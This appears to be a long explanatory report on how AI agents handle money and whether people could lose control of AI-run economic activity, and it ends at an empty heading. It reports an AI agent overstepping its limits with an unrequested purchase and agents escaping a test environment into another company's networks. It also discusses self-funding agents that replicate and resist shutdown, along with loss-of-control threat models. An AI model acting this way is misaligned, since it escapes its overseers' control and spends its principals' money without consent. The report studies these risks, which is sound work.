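# Could people lose control of economic activity run by AI? How far present financial systems are from it

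## What it means for people to control money that software spends

Software has paid bills and traded shares for decades on instructions that people wrote in advance. An AI agent is a newer kind of software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as placing an order or sending a payment. In *Intelligent financial system*, a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) say that planning separates agents from the automatic traders long used in markets. An agent can analyse data, then write, test and revise a program to reach a goal. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Munday uses "agentic commerce" to mean AI systems that find products, negotiate purchases and make payments for their users.

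The person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. A principal delegates by giving an agent authority to act within stated limits, and can withdraw that authority. Most agents that handle money work under such limits today, but people disagree about how long that will last. Some expect self-funding agents, which would earn enough to cover their own running costs without a human sponsor. Others think people would lose control of the economy gradually, through ordinary delegation that is convenient at each step. Still others expect banks, courts and regulators to keep people in charge. Judging between these views requires understanding what control over a payment consists of, most of which was established before AI.

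### The path of one payment

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for recording who may authorise what, gives the example of a firm called Acme that owes a supplier $3,800. Jane, who holds payment authority at Acme, has delegated invoice payments to a software agent. Her delegation names the approved vendors, sets limits of $5,000 and $25,000, fixes the currency, forbids the agent from passing on its authority, and requires a biometric check above certain thresholds. The agent never gets open access to Acme's bank account. When it proposes the payment, the system reserves $3,800 so that another request cannot use the same allowance, and issues a one-time permission that is valid only for this payment and then expires. If an invoice falls outside the agent's authority, the agent can only send Jane a proposal. Her approval covers only that transaction and does not change the agent's limits.

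The payment then goes through the ordinary payment system. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand divides an electronic payment into four steps: the payer instructs a bank (instruction), the bank checks that the money is there (authorisation), the bank sets up the transaction with the payee's bank (clearing), and the money moves (settlement). Card payments involve more parties. The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* lists the customer, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the card issuer and the card network.

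People can refuse or limit a payment mainly in the early stages. Jane and her bank can both decline it. Payment systems also have caps, which *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the central bank committee CPMI, defines as limits on the amount a participant may transfer. PYMNTS's *FedNow Increases Transaction Limit to $10 Million* reports that FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, limits each transfer to $10 million and lets banks set lower limits. Payments can be traced at every stage because the institutions verify where a message came from and reconcile their records before settlement.

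Whether a mistaken payment of $3,800 can be reversed depends on the payment rail, meaning the network that moves the money, such as a card scheme, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. CPMI describes final settlement as "irrevocable and unconditional", and the law defines when it happens. After that, the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Payments and payment systems* explains, money comes back only with the recipient's permission. Transfers on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for payments between banks, are final once processed, according to *Wholesale Payment Systems*, a handbook from the FFIEC, a body of US bank regulators. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers that they are not guaranteed to get the money back. Card payments can be easier to reverse. *Using payment cards for your business*, a guide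 for firms in Northern Ireland, says that a cardholder who can show they did not authorise a charge may get it reversed up to 120 days later.

### Who holds the keys

Unlike money in a bank account, digital money on a blockchain can be held without an institution between the owner and the money. The owner spends it through a wallet, software that holds the cryptographic keys, and in the standard design anyone who has the key can spend the money alone. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this a poor fit for autonomous agents and recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits, lists of permitted counterparties, thresholds for human approval and emergency revocation. These limits should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the software directing the agent goes wrong.

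Wang (2026), in *AESP*, contrasts an agent that holds its own wallet on an open network and answers to nobody with one that acts strictly as the legally accountable extension of a human principal. Wang's design lets the agent pay at machine speed but runs each request through eight checks before it reaches the signing key. The checks cover the size of the payment, the time, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether the recipient is new, the minimum balance and the budget. A request that fails a check goes to the owner's device for approval, and the owner can freeze the agent at any time. Wang hypothesises that the checks would block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones.

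Wang states that this guarantee assumes the agent can reach the signing software only through the checks. If someone takes over the agent and calls the signing functions directly, it no longer holds. A firm may therefore believe it has let the agent spend only up to a limit when, because of how an engineer set up the server, it has given the agent unrestricted use of the signing key.

An account holder who delegates spending to an agent must also be able to revoke its authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that this authority is valid only while the account holder continues to authorise it, and that revocation should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any pending action. Without that, delegation starts to look like a transfer of the account. Even good revocation comes after the fact, however. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes how payments that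 each satisfy the rules can together violate the principal's intention. An agent can split a large purchase into small ones, repeat a permitted payment or exploit its timing, and several colluding agents can spread the spending among them. The wallet doesn't catch this because it checks only individual transactions, not the purpose of the total spending.

### Four tests at four levels

In the rest of this report, effective control means that people can, in practice, see what a system does, stop it, redirect it and undo its results at a cost they can bear. Seeing what it does requires records that show which agent paid whom, and under whose authority, early enough for someone to act. Stopping it includes halting any actions it has already queued. Redirecting it means changing its goal or limits, or giving the work to someone else, while the work continues. Undoing its results means getting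 the money back or otherwise restoring the earlier position.

Official definitions of loss of control require less, or something different. *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which corresponds to redirecting and stopping. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that wipes a database against instructions might meet the European definition, read literally, but would not meet the Safety Report's, because its owner can switch it off.

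The tests call for different tools depending on how much activity is in question.

| Level | See | Stop | Redirect | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | A log of payments and permissions | Revoke its credentials | Change its limits, payees or task | Refund or chargeback |
| One firm | A list of all its agents and their combined spending | A kill switch, which halts the firm's automated activity at once | Staff or other software that can take over | Close positions, correct the books, compensate customers |
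| One market | Records that show supervisors who traded what | A circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast | New trading rules, exclusion of a participant | Cancel trades before others build on them |
| Whole economy | Knowledge of who owns and directs production | Joint action by many firms and states | Law, taxes, ownership | Rebuild skills and institutions that people gave up |

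Control at one level does not guarantee control at the next. *SoK* finds that permitted payments from a single wallet can add up to something nobody permitted. The same problem can occur among firms, where each may be able to switch off its own agents but none can stop what the agents do to one another's prices. At the highest level, a government may have full legal power to shut down the software that runs deliveries and payrolls, but it does not have effective control if the population would go hungry before anyone could replace that software.

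### Four cases

A standing order, the oldest case, passes most of the tests even though nobody approves each payment. The US rules in eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers* require the consumer's signed or similarly authenticated consent at the outset. The consumer can then stop a payment by telling the bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days ahead, and must normally receive ten days' notice if the amount will change. Payments are harder to undo, because after settlement the consumer depends on a refund. But the sums are predictable and the next payment is easy to stop, so the lack of human approval for each payment is not by itself a loss of control.

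A firm that runs a trading program with fixed rules can read the rules, rewrite them or switch the program off, and it can reverse a position at whatever price the market then offers. Aldasoro and colleagues describe early rule-based systems as generally easy to interpret, but rigid and in need of much supervision. Even a program that does exactly what its owner wrote can add to a market fall that no owner can stop alone. Aldasoro and colleagues connect such programs with herding and cascades, and give the US stock market crash of 1987 as an example.

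A shopping agent with a spending cap is less predictable. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, a commentary by the law firm Ashfords, describes the payment as the result of a system interpreting standing objectives, where previously a person reviewed one transaction and clicked "confirm". The cap limits the loss, but it does not ensure that the agent buys the right thing or that it should be buying at all. Stix and colleagues cite a user who told OpenAI's agent Operator just to find the cheapest option. Operator made a purchase anyway, although OpenAI had trained it to ask first.

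The user in such a case can see the charge, withdraw the card and change the instruction. It is less clear whether the user can get the money back. The US consumer finance regulator's official interpretation (CFPB, 2016) says that someone who lends a card to a family member or co-worker bears the full loss if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the bank had already been notified. The regulator wrote this about people, not software. In Britain, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported a lawyer's view that liability could be allocated only after establishing whether the agent had exceeded its authority. Ashfords, another law firm, notes that the government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on consent and liability need to change.

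The hardest of the four cases is an agent whose owner has died. By the standard of *Delegation Rights*, authority that depends on continuing consent can hardly outlive the person who gave it. In practice, the outcome depends on who holds the keys. If the agent spends from a bank account, the bank can block payments when it learns of the death and deal with whoever administers the estate. Wang's design accepts a freeze order only if the owner's key has signed it, so heirs without that key could not freeze the agent. Unusual requests would wait indefinitely for approval, while routine payments would continue within the old limits until the money ran out. The heirs might see every transaction on the blockchain and have a perfect legal claim, but still fail the test of stopping the agent. An agent that alone held the keys and earned more than it spent would not run out of money.

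### Losses, frauds and layoffs

Losing money is different from losing control. An agent that buys a share within its limits has done what its principal allowed, even if the share halves in value the next day. An agent that makes a steady profit is still out of control if nobody can switch it off.

Fraud committed with the help of AI is also a separate problem. When a thief uses an agent to empty someone's account, the victim has lost control of that account, but a person is still directing the software, and the police have someone to look for. This is a loss of control in the sense used here only if the thief cannot stop the agent either.

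Of the things people confuse with losing control, job loss is the most closely related to it. A firm can still replace its whole accounts department with agents and keep full power to halt them. Aldasoro and colleagues accordingly treat large-scale displacement of workers as a disruption of the real economy that affects finance, separate from the question of how closely anyone supervises the systems. Job loss does weaken control in one way, because a firm that no longer employs anyone who knows the work will find it harder to redirect it.

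### How bad a loss of control can be

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI and found 40, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. They rate each by severity (how many people suffer and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and sort events into three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Meaning | Economic example |
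|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Operator's unrequested purchase |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and costly to contain | An AI system steals about $3 billion from financial systems |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | None |

The line between Deviation and Bounded is at about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. They convert costs into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion), where $550 trillion is roughly what they estimate human extinction would cost. The line is at a score of 62, and the $3 billion theft scores 64, just above it.

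The largest economic event among the twelve is Critch and Russell's "production web", which scores about 90. In it, people struggle to agree on when and how to shut down a network of automated production, and must eventually do so by physical means. Even in the best case, decades of economic dislocation follow. Stix and colleagues estimate the loss at $16.7 trillion, which they call conservative, by applying the 15% fall in world output of 1929–32 to today's world economy of $111.3 trillion. An economic event could therefore reach anywhere from Deviation, where real cases already exist, to the upper part of Bounded. It could reach Strict only by setting off something that killed everyone, and the economic damage would then no longer be the main harm.

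Stix and colleagues score severity and persistence from the same cost estimate, so one score cannot be high while the other is low. This weakness in the scale matters especially for money. A crash that destroys a trillion dollars in an afternoon and then ends would rank far above a small self-funding agent that nobody can ever switch off, although people have lost more control over the agent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cases where severity and persistence differ need research.

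They also leave human disempowerment outside their scope because its nature is uncertain, and list how to quantify it as an open question. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them there step by step, might never produce an event whose cost could be measured in money. Stix and colleagues do warn that loss of control can be "a creeping problem", in which people cannot say when they lost it.

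## The case that AI agents could soon pay for their own operation

Most software left without an owner stops when nobody pays for the computer it runs on. An agent that earned enough to pay that bill could keep running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), computer scientists in Singapore and at Berkeley, call such agents a near-term possibility in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They argue that people should prepare for these agents now, but say they do not advocate building one.

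The argument starts from the fact that today's agents depend on a human operator for computing power and tools, so the operator's budget limits how long an agent can run. This gives people a form of control that works even when they have stopped watching the agent. If an agent could earn money and buy computing power with it, it could keep running after the operator lost interest or disappeared.

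### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties. Operational independence means it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it obtains and uses enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single party could easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

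An agent can meet the definition of persistence even if several parties acting together could shut it down. The definition is therefore weaker than the International AI Safety Report's idea of a system with no clear path back to human control.

Qu and colleagues arrange the properties as a progression, from a tool with a sponsor to an agent that no single party directs.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays | What ends it |
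|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out tasks of many steps with software tools | A human sponsor | Stopping the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend money, and earn enough to cover its costs | The agent, from its earnings | Its host closing the server or account, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies elsewhere that continue its work | The agent and its copies | People closing copies faster than new ones start |
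| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code as well | The agent and its copies | Joint action that outpaces its changes |

A self-funding agent is at Level 2. People can still stop it by going to its host, so self-funding alone is not a loss of control. People in blockchain circles call an agent "self-sovereign" if it holds its own private keys and can pay for its own computing, according to *Sovereign Agents* (2026). Qu and colleagues would place such an agent no higher than Level 2, so someone who announces a self-sovereign agent may be claiming much less than the Level 4 definition requires.

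Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that, even at Level 4, change only how they pursue a goal fixed by the developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. They regard agents that rewrite their own goals as a separate and poorly understood problem.

### Two conditions

The step to Level 2 depends on money. Over some period, such as a week, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

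E[R] ≥ C_op

Operating cost has five parts: running the AI model, paying for outside tools, renting computing and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent expects to earn $200 a week and spends $120 on the model, $20 on tools, $30 on servers and $5 on fees. That leaves $25, but if failed attempts cost another $40, the agent loses $15 a week and still needs a sponsor. Even an agent whose income covers its costs on average can run out of money in a bad month if it has no reserves.

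The step to Level 3 depends on speed. New copies must start faster than people shut old ones down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Each λ is a rate, such as copies per week. If ten copies start in a typical week and people close eight, the group grows, but it could still die out. In the standard model of births and deaths, where copies start and stop independently and at random, a line that begins with one copy dies out with probability λ_takedown / λ_spawn, which here is 80%. That probability falls as the group grows, but the model leaves out the possibility that one hosting company bans many copies on the same day.

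An agent that only breaks even cannot pay for a copy, so Level 3 requires a surplus. The faster people shut down copies, the larger that surplus must be. Copies that sell the same service compete with one another, which pushes down its price.

### Why some people expect it soon

Qu and colleagues argue that agents are completing long projects more reliably and gaining more realistic ways to earn money. They cite Anthropic's agents, which wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) with little ongoing guidance, and people who have set the agent system OpenClaw to trading and freelance work. Running costs are also falling. The AI company MiniMax puts the cost of operating its M2.5 model at about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Qu and colleagues argue that the mechanisms a Level 4 agent would need already exist separately, although they don't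 give a year for "near-term".

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants such agents to exist and describes a future in which they are economic peers of humans, owning assets and making binding agreements. Xu says that today's agents can't do this because a person always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Xu expects blockchains to remove that dependence, since anyone can create an account on them without identity papers and payments can be as small as a fraction of a cent. Qu's group agrees with Xu about what keeps agents tied to people, but sees the tie as a safeguard.

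A few projects already attempt something similar. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), Spore.fun has since 2024 run agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. Qu and colleagues concede that most of these systems have a single source of income, typically meme coins, tokens that people buy largely because they are popular online. An agent that lives on such sales is being sponsored by a crowd rather than paid for work that someone needs.

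CryptoRank reports that on 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen announced on the social network X the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, replied "Bro, this is wrong", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. Buterin was objecting to AI operating without human involvement, so the exchange does not help to establish whether Wen's agent covered its costs.

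Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* makes the most confident forecast. The newsletter essay adopts the term "self-sovereign" and calls such agents inevitable. It discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. The essay calls those agents rogue but not sovereign. Their weights, the numbers that make up an AI model, stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could ultimately have cut the power. The agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on.

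Xu writes that machines have no drive of their own to survive. Hyperdimensional argues that they do not need one to try to keep themselves running, because an agent with any long-term objective has reason to protect its access to the money and computing it needs to reach that objective. A simulation in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) offers some support: agents that needed energy to keep operating produced and traded goods without instructions to do so. However, the experimenters had made continued operation depend on energy, and an agent whose sponsor pays its bills does not face that pressure.

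Someone could also set an agent loose on purpose. The Hyperdimensional essay reports encounters with people, some with considerable resources, who say they intend to release groups of self-sovereign agents as performance art or out of conviction. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on an accident or on a developer who expects a profit.

Not everyone who holds this view wants a ban. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that outlawing every self-sovereign agent would push the lawful ones into crime. It proposes permanent identifiers, so that people can trace an agent's actions and exclude offenders from legitimate business. AI Frontiers describes an August 2026 workshop that produced related proposals, including limits within the financial system on how much money a rogue agent could acquire.

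### Two economies side by side

An agent that traded only with other agents in a closed system could do little harm to anyone outside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, examines how closed such a system could be. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and classifies these economies by origin and permeability. Someone may design the economy deliberately, or it may emerge as people and firms adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy affect each other.

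Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it. A completely sealed one would be useless, because agents create value for people by doing things like booking their hotels or handling their paperwork. No single actor controls how permeable the agent economy is. A hotel that refused bookings from agents would lose customers to one that accepted them, and its refusal would do little to protect the wider economy. Insulation is therefore a collective action problem, since many firms would have to hold back together. If nobody solves it, agents will take part in the existing economy.

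In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a similar failure among AI agents could spread to the wider economy, and that people will often be unable to oversee these systems in real time because they make thousands of decisions in an instant. They suggest, among other measures, a separate currency for agents, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money. They say this would insulate the wider economy only partly. Making the currency easier to exchange would make it more useful to people but would also protect them less.

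In *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2025) predicts that the risk of the next crash will come from an economy of AI agents. Korinek, an economist who also worked on the Bank for International Settlements paper about AI in finance, was speaking to a workshop of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. He described this agent economy developing in parallel with the human one, with feedback loops that could speed up growth as better AI models help to train their successors. He expects the risk to come from the agent economy because automated "portfolio insurance" contributed to financial instability in 1987, flash crashes followed in later decades, and AI agents are both faster and more opaque than those earlier programs.

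Korinek also saw a parallel payments system forming around API credits, which customers buy from AI companies and spend on using their models. In mid-2025 he put this market at about $10 billion a quarter, six times its size a year before. Dollars fully backed the credits, but the amount of computing a credit could buy was unstable because the price of using a model was falling quickly. While fully backed, such credits resemble prepaid vouchers more than bank deposits. They would pose a more serious financial risk if firms began lending them to one another or issued more than they could honour.

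Korinek bases the prediction of a crash on analogy and gives no probability for it in the slides. A year later, at the European Central Bank's annual forum, the finance professor Itay Goldstein described a more specific mechanism. He said that trading algorithms can coordinate on a manipulative price path, creating bubbles that lead to crashes, according to The Star's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

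None of these market failures requires an agent that pays for its own operation. Level 1 agents alone could cause a crash, even though each has an owner who can switch it off. The warnings from Korinek and Goldstein are reasons to worry about control over markets, but they don't make Qu and colleagues' forecast more likely. The two concerns would overlap if ownerless agents became common traders, because supervisors would have no owner to contact. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that operate independently of individual people to eventually outnumber personal assistants.

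### Does the evidence support "near-term"?

Qu and colleagues concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions is limited. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That result is a year old, and models have improved quickly since. They also identified a lack of tests that measured both revenue and cost. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) have since run such a test in simulation, *AutoVend*, in which four of five agents managing vending machines did worse than a simple rule-based program.

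Real markets so far provide little evidence that AI agents will soon pay for themselves. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million payments in 30 days through x402, a system built for payments by software, totalling only $639,049, or less than $8 per seller. In cryptocurrency trading, where many of the claims originate, *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that most "agents" do not trade autonomously. Even for four projects with public blockchain addresses, outsiders could not establish whether a person was approving the transactions.

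Qu and colleagues accept that the difficulty of earning a living may delay self-funding agents, but argue that an agent could get by on one narrow kind of work, or run only when work pays. They also expect falling costs to make more tasks profitable. But costs would fall for competitors too. The Hyperdimensional essay predicts that competition among agents will push the price of gig work down until it covers only their running costs. That would satisfy the first condition but leave nothing to pay for copies. Crime might pay better, and both the essay and Qu's group warn that agents could drift towards it.

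### Hosts and copies

An agent with plenty of money still runs on someone's computer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, describes two kinds of autonomy that are often confused. An agent can have intelligence autonomy, meaning it acts on its own perception and learning, without having execution autonomy, meaning it can resist shutdown. A wallet provides neither kind. It lets the agent pay without human approval, but whoever operates the model or the servers can still switch them off.

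Hu and Fangting reply that some agents now run on networks of independent computers designed so that no one can shut them down. On such a network, they write, an agent "can only go bankrupt", and anyone can revive it by adding money to its wallet, even decades later. Their work is speculative design, but it exposes a gap in the host objection, which assumes a host that people can identify and persuade. Their agent would still need somebody to keep the network running, and if it went bankrupt, it would again depend on a sponsor.

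Qu and colleagues answer that an agent could spread across providers and countries. They say central control would affect how common such agents are but could not rule them out. This is plausible, but the agent also depends on its model. If every copy buys access to a commercial model from the same company, they will all stop when that company cancels the access. An agent can avoid this only if it can run or obtain a model elsewhere, which makes each copy more expensive. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the possible threats and call for research into which threats are realistic.

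### Parts that may not work together

Even if the necessary mechanisms already exist, they might not work together as one system. Qu and colleagues themselves note that small errors accumulate in long tasks as agents build on their earlier output. An agent that handled each step correctly 99.9% of the time and could not recover from a mistake would complete 1,000 steps without failure only about 37% of the time. When an agent adapts, a change that raises its earnings may also break something that used to work, and copies made afterwards would inherit the fault.

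Qu and colleagues say that scaling alone will not remove these barriers. Their forecast therefore depends on larger models, cheaper computing and research progress whose timing nobody knows. The Hyperdimensional essay is less cautious and says today's leading systems may well have the required abilities already. The Hugging Face incident, however, is evidence of skill at breaking into computers. It did not test whether agents could earn enough to cover their costs, and the agents involved did not try to move to other machines.

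### Would anyone build one?

A developer who hopes to profit from an agent has a reason to keep control of it. Qu and colleagues respond that platforms are the greater threat to such a developer because they can suspend accounts or change their policies, and that a more independent agent would survive these disruptions and earn more. This explains why a developer might want an agent that is independent of platforms, but not why the developer would also give up control. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet or their surplus with the developer, and they acknowledge that someone who can withdraw money from a shared wallet can hold the agent back.

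Their stronger answer is that people who are not seeking profit, such as experimenters, ideologues and criminals, may release an agent anonymously, and legal liability will not deter someone who expects never to be found. Regulation would then reduce the number of such agents but not prevent all of them.

Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that a handful of agents would hardly matter by arguing that early malware, botnets and blockchains also looked marginal at first. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are an imperfect precedent because they run on machines that their victims pay for, so they never had to meet the first condition. Bitcoin is a closer precedent because it has lasted for years without a central operator by paying the people who run its computers, partly in newly issued coins. But Bitcoin's income depends on people continuing to value those coins, whereas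 an agent that supported itself by selling its work would have to keep finding customers in competition with other agents, including those whose owners still paid their bills.

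## The case that control would slip away through ordinary delegation

People might also lose control to agents that have owners, stay within their limits and never try to escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI becomes the better choice for one task after another. The same group made this case at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Jan Kulveit's summary in a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), is that the economy and the state serve people mostly because people are useful to them, so we should expect them to serve people less when human thinking stops being useful.

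### Why economies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Customers can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running. Customers can pay for it because they also do work that somebody values. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century.

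People influence this system deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or vote for regulation. They also influence it just by being necessary. An economy that can't run without workers has to keep them fed, trained and reasonably willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen an economy without it. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," said David Duvenaud, a co-author, in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

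The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that there is much control to lose. "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" he asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that no single body was ever in charge. But he argues that human preferences, though unequally weighted, still shaped what happened, and that a system that failed people badly enough eventually broke down or had to change. This makes the claim narrower and easier to defend. People never had the power to plan the economy, but they would lose a limit on how badly it could treat them.

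### The cheaper substitute

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both the calculating and the deciding, which would leave people less and less work to move to. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, has modelled what would happen if computers could do all economically valuable work. Wages would converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, since no employer would pay more than that. Labour's share of GDP would converge to zero as growth in computing kept raising output. The model assumes such AI exists, so it is not evidence that anyone will build it.

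Wages may be a poor warning sign. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified trajectory, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before AI takes over the last ones.

People could lose control even if no firm makes a mistake. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. It takes years to train an accountant, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also pay payroll taxes and must follow rules on wages and safety, while few such rules apply to software. If students and firms believe that AI will soon do the accounts, fewer people train as accountants, and firms then need the AI because they cannot find anyone else.

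### A pension fund whose savers own everything

In a hypothetical pension fund with 100,000 savers, the trustees let an AI system choose the investments because it earns more, after fees, than the human managers did. Later they let it vote the fund's shares too, because the fund invests in thousands of companies and nobody on the staff can read every resolution. Meanwhile, those companies let AI handle their purchasing and pricing, then hiring, and finally strategy. Every system follows its instructions, the savers still own everything in the fund, and their pensions are growing.

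The savers can look up their balance, the fund's holdings and every vote it has cast. Few of them could say why the system voted as it did without asking another AI system, and by then the companies would have acted on thousands of further decisions. The savers formally pass this test, but in practice they pass only if the explanations are honest and arrive in time.

They can also stop their own fund's system, because the trustees can dismiss it. But if every other manager uses similar AI, they will only replace one system with another. If all the funds and companies switched off their systems together, too few people might still know how to do the work.

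Redirecting the companies is harder. The trustees could order the fund to vote for boards that keep human managers. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem, describes a scenario in which boards change course against their AI's advice and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. The savers would pay for the change out of their pensions. As overruling the AI became more expensive, they could lose effective control without any change in their legal rights.

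The fund can sell its shares, but this can't fully undo the results, because it doesn't bring back the analysts and managers who left years ago. The savers therefore pass most of the tests for their own fund but fail most of them for the economy as a whole. Some of the distance between savers and companies is older than AI. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that a long chain of middlemen already separates pension savers from the companies their money is invested in, and that savers have no say over those companies.

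Kulveit and colleagues would call the savers' position relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. The savers are a long way from that. They would reach it only if somebody or something else had more money to spend than they do.

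### Would ownership be enough?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, doesn't see how people would lose control of the economy this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but says they will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. All income goes to these human owners if AI systems earn no wages, and if they do, competition from new copies should push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. Davidson expects economic power to concentrate in the few people who own a lot of capital, which would be bad for everyone else but wouldn't disempower humanity.

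Millidge had already argued that capital offers less protection than it seems to. The landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, yet within 100 to 200 years it was at best a minor force. The growth came from factories and railways, which mostly had new owners. Someone who invests in an index of today's companies would miss new companies in the same way. If existing owners keep a fraction *c* of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they have *c*ⁿ of that share left after *n* rounds. At 99% per round, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real fraction is probably below 50%, and at 50% they would have less than 1% of their original share after seven rounds. Faster growth would shorten the rounds.

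The aristocrats, however, lost their position to other people. Millidge's arithmetic describes a loss for humanity only if the wealth the old owners lose goes to AI systems that can hold property, or to companies that no person owns. Davidson sees no competitive pressure toward either outcome, because an owner can let an AI make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, however good the advice they received. Another participant pointed out that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules favour the few humans with access, which is Davidson's own conclusion.

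Kulveit's own reply is stronger. He argues that property has value only while a state enforces it, so people who live on capital depend on the state more than people who can also work. He also says ownership can become a formality. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century, but the monarch, who at first had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, no longer has either power. A reader objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion and an execution, not quiet drift. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is weak evidence that people would give up the power without noticing.

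In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit extends the point about property into a general criticism of how economists model the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially any work people do. He says they change the numbers in their models but assume that the structure of society stays the same, which makes most of this modelling irrelevant or misleading. If he is right, we should trust Davidson's reasoning about capital income less, but also be careful about using models like Restrepo's to support the opposite side.

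### Agents that do what they are told

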